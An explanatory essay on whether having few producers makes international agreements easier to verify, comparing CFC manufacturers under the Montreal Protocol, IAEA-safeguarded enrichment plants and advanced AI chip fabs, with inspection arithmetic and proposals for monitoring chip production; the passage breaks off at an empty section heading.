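# Few producers and treaty verification: CFC makers, uranium enrichment plants and advanced chip fabs

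## The three goods and how many plants make them

International agreements that limit a product need verification, in which outsiders with some independence from a party establish whether it keeps its commitments. Writers on several quite different agreements have claimed that verification is easier when only a few plants can make the product. Inspectors then have few places to watch, and negotiators have few owners to win over.

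The claim has recently appeared in AI policy. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations, gives five reasons for checking AI developers through their computing hardware. The last is that production is concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so the board reasons that a verification system would need the agreement of fewer players.

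The records of two older regimes provide a way to test this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two materials from which states make nuclear weapons. The usual contrast is carbon dioxide, which comes from too many places for anyone to visit. These cases differ in what Owen Greene, a British scholar of treaty verification, calls "monitorability", meaning how easily people can observe and measure what an agreement covers. Having few producers is one feature that might raise it.

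"Few producers" can mean few firms, few plants or few host states, and these numbers often differ. Treaties bind states and inspectors visit plants, but the best-known figure for CFCs is the number of firms.

### CFCs

A CFC is a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel sprays from cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronic parts. The political scientist Robert Falkner explains in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that CFCs appealed to industry because they do not burn and are barely toxic, which is a rare combination. They are also stable enough to drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of that light. Scientists first proposed this link in 1974. Halons, which are related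 gases that contain bromine and are used in fire extinguishers, also destroy ozone, and the Montreal Protocol limits them too.

To make a CFC, a chemical company reacts hydrogen fluoride with a chlorine compound such as carbon tetrachloride over a catalyst, then distils the product and stores it under pressure. Hydrogen fluoride is corrosive and very poisonous, and the process needs a steady supply of both ingredients. The work therefore belongs in a fixed chemical plant with special piping and tanks, though it is ordinary work for the chemical industry.

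CFC users, by contrast, ranged in Falkner's account from small refrigerator repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers, and were too varied to coordinate. Most of the gas escaped from their equipment and products, such as old refrigerators and spray cans, all over the world. The Montreal Protocol limits what countries produce and import. This is upstream control, which means regulating a good where firms make it or bring it into a country rather than where people use or release it. The protocol exempts feedstock use, in which a factory consumes the chemical as raw material for another one, because little of it should then reach the air.

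The familiar count of CFC producers comes from two joint programmes that the leading producers set up in late 1987 and early 1988, just after governments signed the protocol. One programme tested possible substitutes for their effects on the environment, and the other tested them for toxicity. Falkner counts thirteen CFC producers among the founding members, and membership had grown to seventeen by the mid-1990s. DuPont, of the United States, was the world's largest producer. Other leading producers were ICI in Britain and Atochem in France.

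The dozen or so producers are firms, and a large one could run plants in several countries. The count also leaves out most of the later production in the developing world. China became the largest producer after the rich countries shut their own plants in 1996, according to UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*, and its CFC output peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998. China alone once had more than thirty factories making CFCs or halons. Six were left by the middle of 2007, when it closed five of them in one ceremony. India and South Korea were also producers. "About a dozen producers" is therefore a fair description of the rich countries' big chemical companies around 1987, but not of the number of factories an inspector would have had to visit worldwide.

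### Enriched uranium and separated plutonium

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium with 20% or more as high enriched uranium.

Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's nuclear programme, describes the usual route to enriched uranium. Miners dig out the ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns that into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The gas then goes into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators link them into cascades, in which each stage feeds the next. A commercial plant holds many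 thousands of centrifuges in large halls. The same kind of machine can make reactor fuel or weapon material, depending on how the operator connects the stages and how long the gas circulates.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it, a step called reprocessing. Workers chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically extract the plutonium and leftover uranium. Spent fuel is so radioactive that this work requires thick shielding and remote handling, which is why reprocessing plants have been heavy concrete buildings. The plutonium can be mixed with uranium to make new reactor fuel, or used in weapons.

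Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency's standard agreement calls for it to concentrate on the stages of the nuclear fuel cycle that involve material from which a state could readily make a weapon. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) names enrichment and reprocessing as examples of the sensitive processes that draw more of its effort, so this section counts the plants that carry them out.

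The tables annexed to the IAEA's annual report for 2023 list every facility under safeguards by name. Of the 724 facilities, 267 were power reactors and only 20 were enrichment plants. The enrichment plants were in nine states: five in Brazil, four in Argentina, three each in Iran and Japan, and one each in Britain, China, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Another 11 facilities were reprocessing plants, with six in Japan, two in Italy and one each in Belgium, France and Germany.

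Both numbers include plants that are planned but not yet built and plants that their owners are dismantling. They also count small and large plants equally. Judging by their names, two of Argentina's four enrichment entries are a mock-up laboratory and a pilot plant, and each counts as much as Georges Besse II, the French industrial plant. Equal counting may suit an inspector, since a small plant can matter as much as a large one, but the total of 20 overstates how many plants supply the world's reactors.

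The tables list no enrichment or reprocessing plants in Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan or Israel. Russia has the largest enrichment industry in the world, but its only entry is a storage site at Angarsk. These gaps exist because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) to accept full safeguards, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. The five have volunteered some facilities that have no military role, as Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* explains. The other three accept inspection only at particular sites. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA applied safeguards in 189 states in 2023, of which 181 had a comprehensive agreement covering all their nuclear material. The remaining eight are the five weapon states plus India, Israel and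 Pakistan. The plant tables also omit North Korea, which has had no IAEA inspectors on its soil since 2009.

A listed site is a plant that the inspectors know of and may visit or monitor. An undeclared plant is one that makes the controlled good and that its owners have kept secret from the inspectors. A Russian enrichment plant is neither, because its location is public but the IAEA has no right to enter unless Moscow offers it for inspection.

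Listing a plant does not guarantee access to it. Since the armed attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities in June 2025, the IAEA has had to press for information about them. In November 2025 it reminded Iran that Iran still owed a report on the affected sites and the material in them (IAEA 2026). The ability to make weapon material also extends beyond the operators of the 31 plants. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI points out that every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make it.

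### Advanced AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images for video games. A GPU does many calculations at the same time, as AI models require. Some large technology companies, such as Google with its tensor processing units, also design chips for their own narrower purposes.

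The firm whose name is on a chip usually did not make it. Nvidia, which has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs, designs chips but owns no factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips for other companies. In the foundry's factory, called a fab, machines build up circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine sets the pattern by shining light through or off a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or add material where the pattern allows, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The resulting switches are so small that a speck of dust can ruin them, so the whole process runs in filtered air. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* ranks the most advanced fabs among the most complex and expensive production facilities anywhere. They take years to build, and only a firm with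 enormous sales can earn back the cost.

Three firms compete to make the most advanced chips: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC is far ahead. The OECD puts its 2024 share at more than 60% of all contract chipmaking and about 90% of contracts for the most advanced chips. TSMC's leadership has claimed a 99% share of AI chips, but Chinese firms have since expanded their production. Samsung is the second-largest foundry. Intel, after falling behind, has reportedly begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States.

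The number of advanced chip fabs depends on which generation of chip counts as advanced and on what counts as one fab, because the companies build in phases, with several connected buildings on one campus. The firms are easier to count than the buildings. The leading-edge campuses are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and each firm has a few.

Further back in the supply chain, only one firm, the Dutch company ASML, has managed to sell the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that fabs use to print the finest patterns. Its two rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, sell only older kinds of equipment, including deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength and prints coarser features. A fab can get finer patterns out of DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. EUV is the standard example of a chokepoint, a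 stage of a supply chain that one or very few firms control and that others cannot bypass. ASML also depends on its own suppliers, and it owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half of the HBM market. Samsung and Micron, an American firm, are the other main suppliers.

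| Good | Date | Firms | Plants | Host states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, members of the joint testing programmes | 1987–88 | 13 | More than the number of firms | Mostly rich countries |
| The same | Mid-1990s | 17 | As above | As above |
| CFCs and halons in China | Peak | Not counted | More than 30 | 1 |
| The same | Mid-2007, before the closures | Not counted | 6 | 1 |
| Enriched uranium, plants under IAEA safeguards | 2023 | Not counted | 20 | 9 |
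| Separated plutonium, plants under IAEA safeguards | 2023 | Not counted | 11 | 5 |
| Leading-edge processors | 2025 | 3 | A few campuses per firm | Chiefly Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| EUV lithography machines | 2025 | 1 | 1 main assembly site | The Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2025 | 3 main suppliers | A few campuses per firm | Chiefly South Korea |

### Carbon dioxide, the contrast

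The carbon dioxide that warms the climate is a by-product, mostly of burning coal, oil and gas, and its sources vary enormously in size. The largest are the thousands of power stations, steelworks, refineries and cement kilns. Kilns release the gas both from their fuel and from the limestone they heat. Smaller sources include roughly 100,000 merchant ships, more than a billion road vehicles, and the boilers and stoves in people's homes. Farmers and loggers add more by clearing forest, where the emissions have no single outlet.

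Most of these are diffuse emitters, sources too numerous for inspectors to visit more than a tiny share. The refrigerators and spray cans that leaked CFCs were also diffuse emitters. Fewer sites produce the fuels that release the carbon dioxide when burned, but they still include several hundred oil refineries and thousands of coal mines.

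## The view that few producers make an agreement checkable

Some argue that having few producers makes an agreement checkable. If a controlled good can come only from a handful of known plants, people who watch those plants know how much of it exists.

### What makes a good easy to watch

Greene (1994), in *On Verifiability, and How it Could Matter for International Environmental Agreements*, divided the ability to verify a commitment into monitorability and "assessability", which is the ease of comparing what inspectors observe with what the party promised. Assessability depends mostly on wording. If a commitment is vague, nobody can establish whether a state has broken it, even with perfect information about what the state did.

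How easily something can be monitored depends partly on its physical and social characteristics. A large, fixed factory complex is, in Greene's words, "nearly always more easily monitored" than small or easily moved items. Permanent features are easier to watch than single events, and work that involves many ordinary civilians is harder to hide than work done by a few soldiers or officials. A leading-edge fab is easier to monitor by all these criteria, because it cannot move, runs day and night and employs many civilians. A spray can of CFCs is harder to monitor because it is small, easy to move and soon empty.

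This argument is more about the size and permanence of plants than their number. The number of producers matters more in Greene's discussion of who holds the information. For activities spread widely through a society, such as fishing or waste disposal, usually only the state can collect complete figures, so outsiders have to trust them, sometimes wrongly. The Soviet Union misreported its whaling to the International Whaling Commission for decades before the truth came out. But where a country has a single producer of an ozone-depleting substance, that company may know by itself whether the country is keeping to its limit. Outsiders can then check the government's report against a second source. Greene also saw that companies might tacitly tolerate one another's cheating. A dozen firms could presumably arrange that more easily than several hundred.

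Negotiators can make an agreement easier to check by writing the commitment around whatever is easiest to measure, for example by regulating the design of oil tankers instead of the oil that crews discharge at sea. Greene gives the example of methane, which comes from so many sources that nobody could reliably measure whether a country had cut its emissions by 10%. Outsiders would have a better chance of checking a government's promise that farmers would flood their rice fields for shorter periods. Upstream control of CFCs follows the same reasoning, as do proposals to govern AI through its chips. The drawback is that what people measure may drift away from what they care about. For example, they could count chips without learning what anyone does with them.

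Greene adds that a ban is usually easier to check than a limit, since inspectors only have to establish whether an activity took place, not how much of it there was. A state may be able to disguise an activity, but doing so costs money and may restrict the activity so much that cheating is no longer worthwhile.

### The arithmetic of inspection

A short formula shows how much the number of sites matters. Suppose that inspectors know of N sites and visit n of them each year, chosen at random. Let p be the chance that a visit to a violating site exposes the violation, and let q be the chance that the violation happens at a listed site in the first place. If there is one violating site, the chance of catching it within the year is

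q × p × n/N

The terms multiply because inspectors catch a violation only if the site is on their list, they choose to inspect it, and they notice what is wrong. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any real regime.

| Case | Listed sites (N) | Visits a year (n) | p | q | Violating sites | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few plants, complete list | 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
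| Diffuse emitters, one cheat | 2,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | About 0.14% |
| Diffuse emitters, mass cheating | 2,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | About 74% |
| Few plants, incomplete list | 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 27% |

With 20 plants, inspectors can visit every one each year, so n/N is 1 and a violator escapes detection only if the visit misses the violation. Twenty is a realistic number. The IAEA had 20 enrichment plants under safeguards in 2023, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Once inspectors reach every plant, they can spend any extra money on raising p, with longer visits or permanent cameras.

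With two million sites, the inspectors make 150 times as many visits but have about one chance in 740 of catching a single cheat. To get back to a 90% chance, they would have to visit all two million. Advocates of the view usually have this comparison in mind.

A large number of small sites can hide a small violation well, but it hides a large one badly. If a state must cheat at 1,000 small sites to gain a meaningful advantage, inspectors have 1,000 chances to catch it. They miss any given violator with a probability of 0.99865, so they miss all 1,000 with a probability of 0.99865 to the power of 1,000, or about 26%. They therefore catch at least one 74% of the time. Treating this as the chance of exposing the whole scheme assumes that one discovery is enough, but a government could blame it on a careless owner.

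The last case is the most damaging to the view. It is the same as the first, except that a cheating state has only a 30% chance of using a listed plant and otherwise uses an undeclared one. The chance of detection falls to 27%, and even perfect visits would raise it only to 30%. If each year's misses are independent, a second year of visits raises detection from 90% to 99% in the first case, but only from 27% to 29.7% in this one. The inspectors would do better to spend their money looking for an undeclared plant.

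Advocates can reply that N and q are linked. If plants are few because they are enormous, expensive and difficult to build, then a secret plant is also difficult to build, and q should be close to 1. This argument is good where difficulty keeps the number of plants down. It is weaker where plants are few for commercial reasons, as with CFCs, which an ordinary chemical company could make.

Real inspectors also do better than the formula suggests, because they follow tips and satellite images instead of choosing sites at random. And a high chance of detection can deter violations because, as Greene observes, a state has a stronger reason to comply when others are more likely to expose a breach.

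### From nuclear inspections to AI chips

Writers on AI took up this reasoning by studying nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how states had verified non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. It found that the strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure. An earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, so in the formula it would have a respectable p but a poor q.

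Baker concluded that, with preparation, verifying rules on the large-scale use of AI chips would be no harder than nuclear verification tasks that states had already managed. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections near or below what states accept for non-proliferation. But the preparation would be substantial. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. The nuclear record of "no known major failure" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are few known attempts at serious cheating and undiscovered violations would not appear in it.

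Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the broader case for regulating AI through hardware. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments could control them:

- Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it.
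- A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- Computing power is easy to measure and report.
- A small number of firms dominate several steps of the supply chain.

Only the last of these is about having few producers, so part of the case for hardware would survive if chipmaking spread. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry of AI chips as one possible policy. They expected better algorithms and hardware to weaken controls over time. They also warned that controls give states a reason to evade them or to build separate supply chains.

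*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of chip factories among ten verification methods. As precedents, it cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors tour chemical plants and review their records, and the on-site inspection rules of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force. It also notes that concealing a factory would defeat such inspections.

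Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) went into more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They separated checking declared uses of AI chips from showing that no undeclared uses exist, much as the formula separates p from q. They described six largely independent ways of gathering evidence, from security features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. They cautioned that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

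Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treated ASML and TSMC as chokepoints where both agreements and inspections could concentrate. They also pointed out that millions of AI chips already exist, too many for inspectors to examine each one closely and often. Chips are easiest to count at the few fabs that make them, before they leave for customers around the world.

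### How inspectors would monitor a fab

The most complete proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the training of AI models. Article VI covers chip production. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, but the draft leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. Other papers suggest methods that the annex might include.

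Scher and Thiergart propose that fab operators first register their plants with a central verifier. Inspectors would then need a way to check whether the register is complete. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking EUV lithography machines. Inspectors could compare ASML's deliveries with the machines they find in declared fabs. This would miss a fab that uses only DUV machines, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also includes surveillance to detect new fab construction.

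The register would cover more than fabs, as Scher and colleagues also want to monitor high-bandwidth memory, testing, the packaging that joins memory to processors, and final assembly. Taiwan needs special treatment because many states do not recognise it and it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It still accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its fabs.

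Inspectors would next check what goes into each plant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracing important tools and components through the supply chain and keeping a global registry of each fab's production volumes, chip specifications and sales. Wasil and colleagues explain that an inspector who finds EUV machines knows what kinds of chip a plant could make. The number of lithography machines and the floor area put an upper limit on how many chips it could make.

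Raw materials are less useful for verification. Scher and Thiergart doubt that they are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. For example, the silicon wafers used to make AI chips can also be used to make phone processors.

Counting wafers in and chips out resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium, but it is harder because some of the chips on every wafer are defective. The share that work, known as the yield, varies and is commercially sensitive. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each holding 60 large processors, for a total of 600,000. If 65% of them work but the operator reports 60%, then 30,000 good chips a month go unrecorded. These numbers are invented, but the gap is large compared with the threshold in the draft treaty, which would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

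Another article of the draft by Scher and colleagues would treat defective AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. An operator could then no longer write off good chips as scrap without showing officials the scrap.

Inspectors may also want to know what kind of chips a fab is making. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples partway through production to confirm that the chips contain any features an agreement requires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that foundries see much of the designs they manufacture, so their engineers could help check that new chips do not exceed an agreed level of performance. Independent experts could also take finished chips apart.

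**Cameras and resident inspectors.** Periodic visits would leave long gaps, so most of these proposals add continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart combine human inspectors with cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's 1,400 surveillance cameras and its 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment, as well as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every US commercial nuclear power plant.

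Their closest precedent for a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. For up to thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of designated plants that had made them. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile, and they x-rayed some. They did not enter the plants, so other secrets stayed protected. Gate checks would work less well at a fab, because a person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which can hold more than a thousand large processors. That is a good reason to watch the later stages as well, since a bare processor is of little use for AI until someone packages it with memory.

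Under Article VI, a plant would have to stop making AI chips if monitoring there is impossible or has not begun, and it could restart only with the technical body's approval. In most regimes, inspectors who are refused entry have to persuade other governments that the refusal is suspicious. This rule would shift the burden of proof to the operator, because refusing entry would force it to stop production.

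It also uses Greene's point that bans are easier to check than limits, at least if the whole plant closes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes satellite images and electricity readings as evidence that a fab has shut down. Neither would show that a fab had stopped making AI chips while continuing to make phone chips, so inspectors would still have to go inside. Scher and colleagues accept this, noting that a total ban on new AI chips, which they consider as a fallback, would still require some monitoring of fabs.

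The draft also limits future capacity. The executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap the world's annual output of AI chips so that no state can stockpile them and then withdraw. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment would require the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing chips for much longer.

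### How feasible the authors think it is

Scher and Thiergart rated their measures for feasibility and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. They gave the top rating, "High", to inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs and to the use of national intelligence to find unregistered plants, and estimated that these would take less than a year. They rated tracking raw materials and components "Medium" and estimated one to three years.

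A "High" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. For all the ratings, they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The ratings are therefore evidence that inspectors could monitor a fab if its owner and government let them in, but they don't show whether either would.

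Scher and colleagues judge that monitoring existing production "seems quite feasible". They estimate that only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, though they acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain. They describe AI chips as easy to tell apart from other chips, because of their large memory and specialised circuits for AI calculations, but they also warn that a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside. Both can be true if inspectors have access to designs or can open up samples, which guards at a gate could not do.

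*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more confident. It argues that there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers that every new chip could be monitored and governments could, in the worst case, halt production. It holds that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today. If an agreement later covered smaller amounts of computing power, hidden data centres would become hard for inspectors to find before hidden fabs did. On this account, q stays high for longest at the fabs.

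The most serious doubts come from Harack and colleagues, who deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. One technical doubt is that a leading-edge chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so a clean sample does not guarantee that the rest are free of hidden circuits. This is a serious problem if the agreement relies on security features inside the chip, but a much smaller one if inspectors only need to know how many chips left the building.

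The other doubt is political and applies in both cases. TSMC and Nvidia stay ahead of their competitors partly through trade secrets, which foreign inspectors might learn by watching production. Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist strongly, on both economic and military grounds, unless someone invents a way to verify production without exposing those secrets. Concentration makes a refusal more damaging, because TSMC makes so many of the most advanced AI chips that inspectors could check very little of the production if it or Taiwan kept them out.

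## The view that profits, substitutes and bargains did the work

Inspectors depend on owners and governments to let them in, so some writers look at why owners and governments accepted limits at all. They argue that the ozone and nuclear regimes held because most parties came to want what the agreements required, and that ease of checking therefore explains little.

This view depends on separating two advantages that having few producers might bring. It might make it easier to catch a party that breaks its promise, which is a verification advantage, or to reach a deal that the producers and their governments are willing to keep, which is a bargaining advantage. A dozen firms that all opposed a limit would be easy to inspect, but their governments might never agree to the limit.

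### Why DuPont changed sides

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont stopped fighting limits on CFCs after about a decade. In the mid-1970s the company had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. Then American consumers turned against spray cans containing CFCs, and the US government banned most of them. European governments did not follow, and European producers kept selling to aerosol makers. The American producers lost about a fifth of the world market and had more capacity than they could use, so they could not raise prices.

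DuPont had already spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Its chemists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale, so the company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s. It could sell a substitute only if governments took CFCs off the market.

In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following summer DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and its environmental manager expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit. An international limit suited the company better than a purely American one, which would again have left its European rivals unrestricted.

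DuPont also expected to make money from the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that they were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Each would need hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep out smaller competitors. Buyers could afford the higher price because the gas is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont had little to lose, as CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987. Falkner puts the share at 0.5% for Hoechst, the largest German producer.

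In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. It spent more than $30 million on substitutes that year and more than $45 million the next. It was racing ICI to produce HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant. In 1988 nobody expected commercial production before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives around the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

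DuPont's managers denied that money drove the decision, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week they made it. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, mainly credits a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who persuaded both the US government and DuPont. His account is compatible with the one based on profit, since the science made regulation likely and the substitutes made it bearable. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that the treaty needed scientific knowledge and political pressure as well as profit.

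The profits were also less certain than this view implies. Electronics firms stopped using CFCs without buying DuPont's replacements. Congress taxed producers' windfall from scarce CFCs and set an end date for some of the substitutes.

CFC substitutes still needed work when the Montreal Protocol was signed, and *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the treaty increased research on them. An earlier version of the paper compared the substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. A different statistical method gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. The treaty therefore created much of the commercial interest that is supposed to explain it. This was possible because the treaty began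 with a modest target, a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999, and governments tightened it as substitutes became available.

### A dozen producers and thousands of users

The large producers could coordinate, unlike the varied user industries. They tested substitutes jointly, and some paired up to develop new ones, as Falkner describes. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so a few companies' investment decisions largely determined how fast the limits could tighten. A negotiator could learn what was technically possible by talking to a dozen firms.

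Having few producers also made their disagreements matter more. DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 and again in 1988. In April 1989 Hoechst committed to ending production by 1995, and Solvay, the only other German producer, did the same. With both producers committed, the German government could press the rest of the European Community to move faster. One or two firms changing their positions would have mattered much less in an industry of several thousand. Rabe (2026) also credits deep divisions among companies, some of which were already patenting the next generation of chemicals.

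The users were less of an obstacle than might be expected from how many there were. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, which the chemical industry considered especially hard to replace. They found other ways to clean the boards or avoided cleaning them, and world consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new gas. These manufacturers' use of ozone-depleting substances was still rising in 1990.

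By late 1988 Hoechst was three years ahead of the Protocol's schedule, and it stopped making CFCs in 1994. Inspectors would have found no violations at its plants, so its compliance is weak evidence that anyone could have caught it cheating. This is the main reason to credit the bargaining advantage more than the verification advantage among the large Western producers.

### How many countries can hold an agreement together

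Although few companies produced CFCs, many countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Swanson and Mason (2002) note in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* that 150 had ratified it by October 1995. Each would have benefited from the others' cuts without making any itself. Economists call this free riding, and there is no world government to prevent it.

The economist Scott Barrett studied when an agreement can be self-enforcing, meaning that its members have their own reasons to join and to punish those who leave. In the simplest version of the model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), N identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country making it an amount c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit d. If z countries cut, each of them gets dz − c, while each of the others gets dz. Since c is larger than d, no country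 would cut on its own.

The members can threaten to stop cutting if anyone leaves. But they can also meet and renegotiate, so the threat is credible only if they would do at least as well by stopping. After one departure, the remaining N − 1 countries each get d(N − 1) − c if they keep cutting and nothing if they stop. They will carry out the threat only if d(N − 1) is no more than c, so N can be at most c/d + 1. The table uses invented values, with a cost of 10.

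| Countries (N) | Value of each cut to every country (d) | Gain to each if all cut | Result for each of the rest if one leaves and they carry on | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | Yes, because the rest would stop |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | No, because the rest would carry on |
| 200 | 0.0502 | 0.04 | −0.01 | Yes, because the rest would stop |

With four countries, the one that leaves gets 12 instead of 6, because the other three would rather keep cutting than punish it. Two hundred countries can keep an agreement, but only when each has almost nothing to gain. Barrett concludes that the number of countries that can cooperate depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to 200 or more.

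N is the number of countries, and it would be the same whether the world had thirteen CFC makers or thirteen thousand. People sometimes confuse it with the number of producers, because small numbers are said to make cooperation easier in both cases. In this model, having few producers could help only indirectly, for instance if they developed substitutes that lowered c. Barrett also warns against applying the theory carelessly to firms, because companies can often sign contracts that a court will enforce, and may be unable to negotiate openly where cooperation between them is illegal.

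The theory at first suggested that the Montreal Protocol had achieved little, and Barrett (1994) took that view in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* supports it with an American estimate from 1988, which implies that the United States would have gained by carrying out the Protocol's terms alone. Doing so would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $1,373 billion. If other countries also took part, its benefits would rise to $3,575 billion.

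That does not show that everyone else would have acted. Swanson and Mason examined CFC production in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the Protocol took effect. Production tended to rise with income until income reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, far above the level in most developing countries. They projected that without the Protocol, world production would have tripled over the next fifty years. Their data end just as the scientific findings were becoming more alarming, so the projection may underestimate what governments would later have done on their own. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the treaty merely recorded what countries already intended to do.

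### The cost of staying outside

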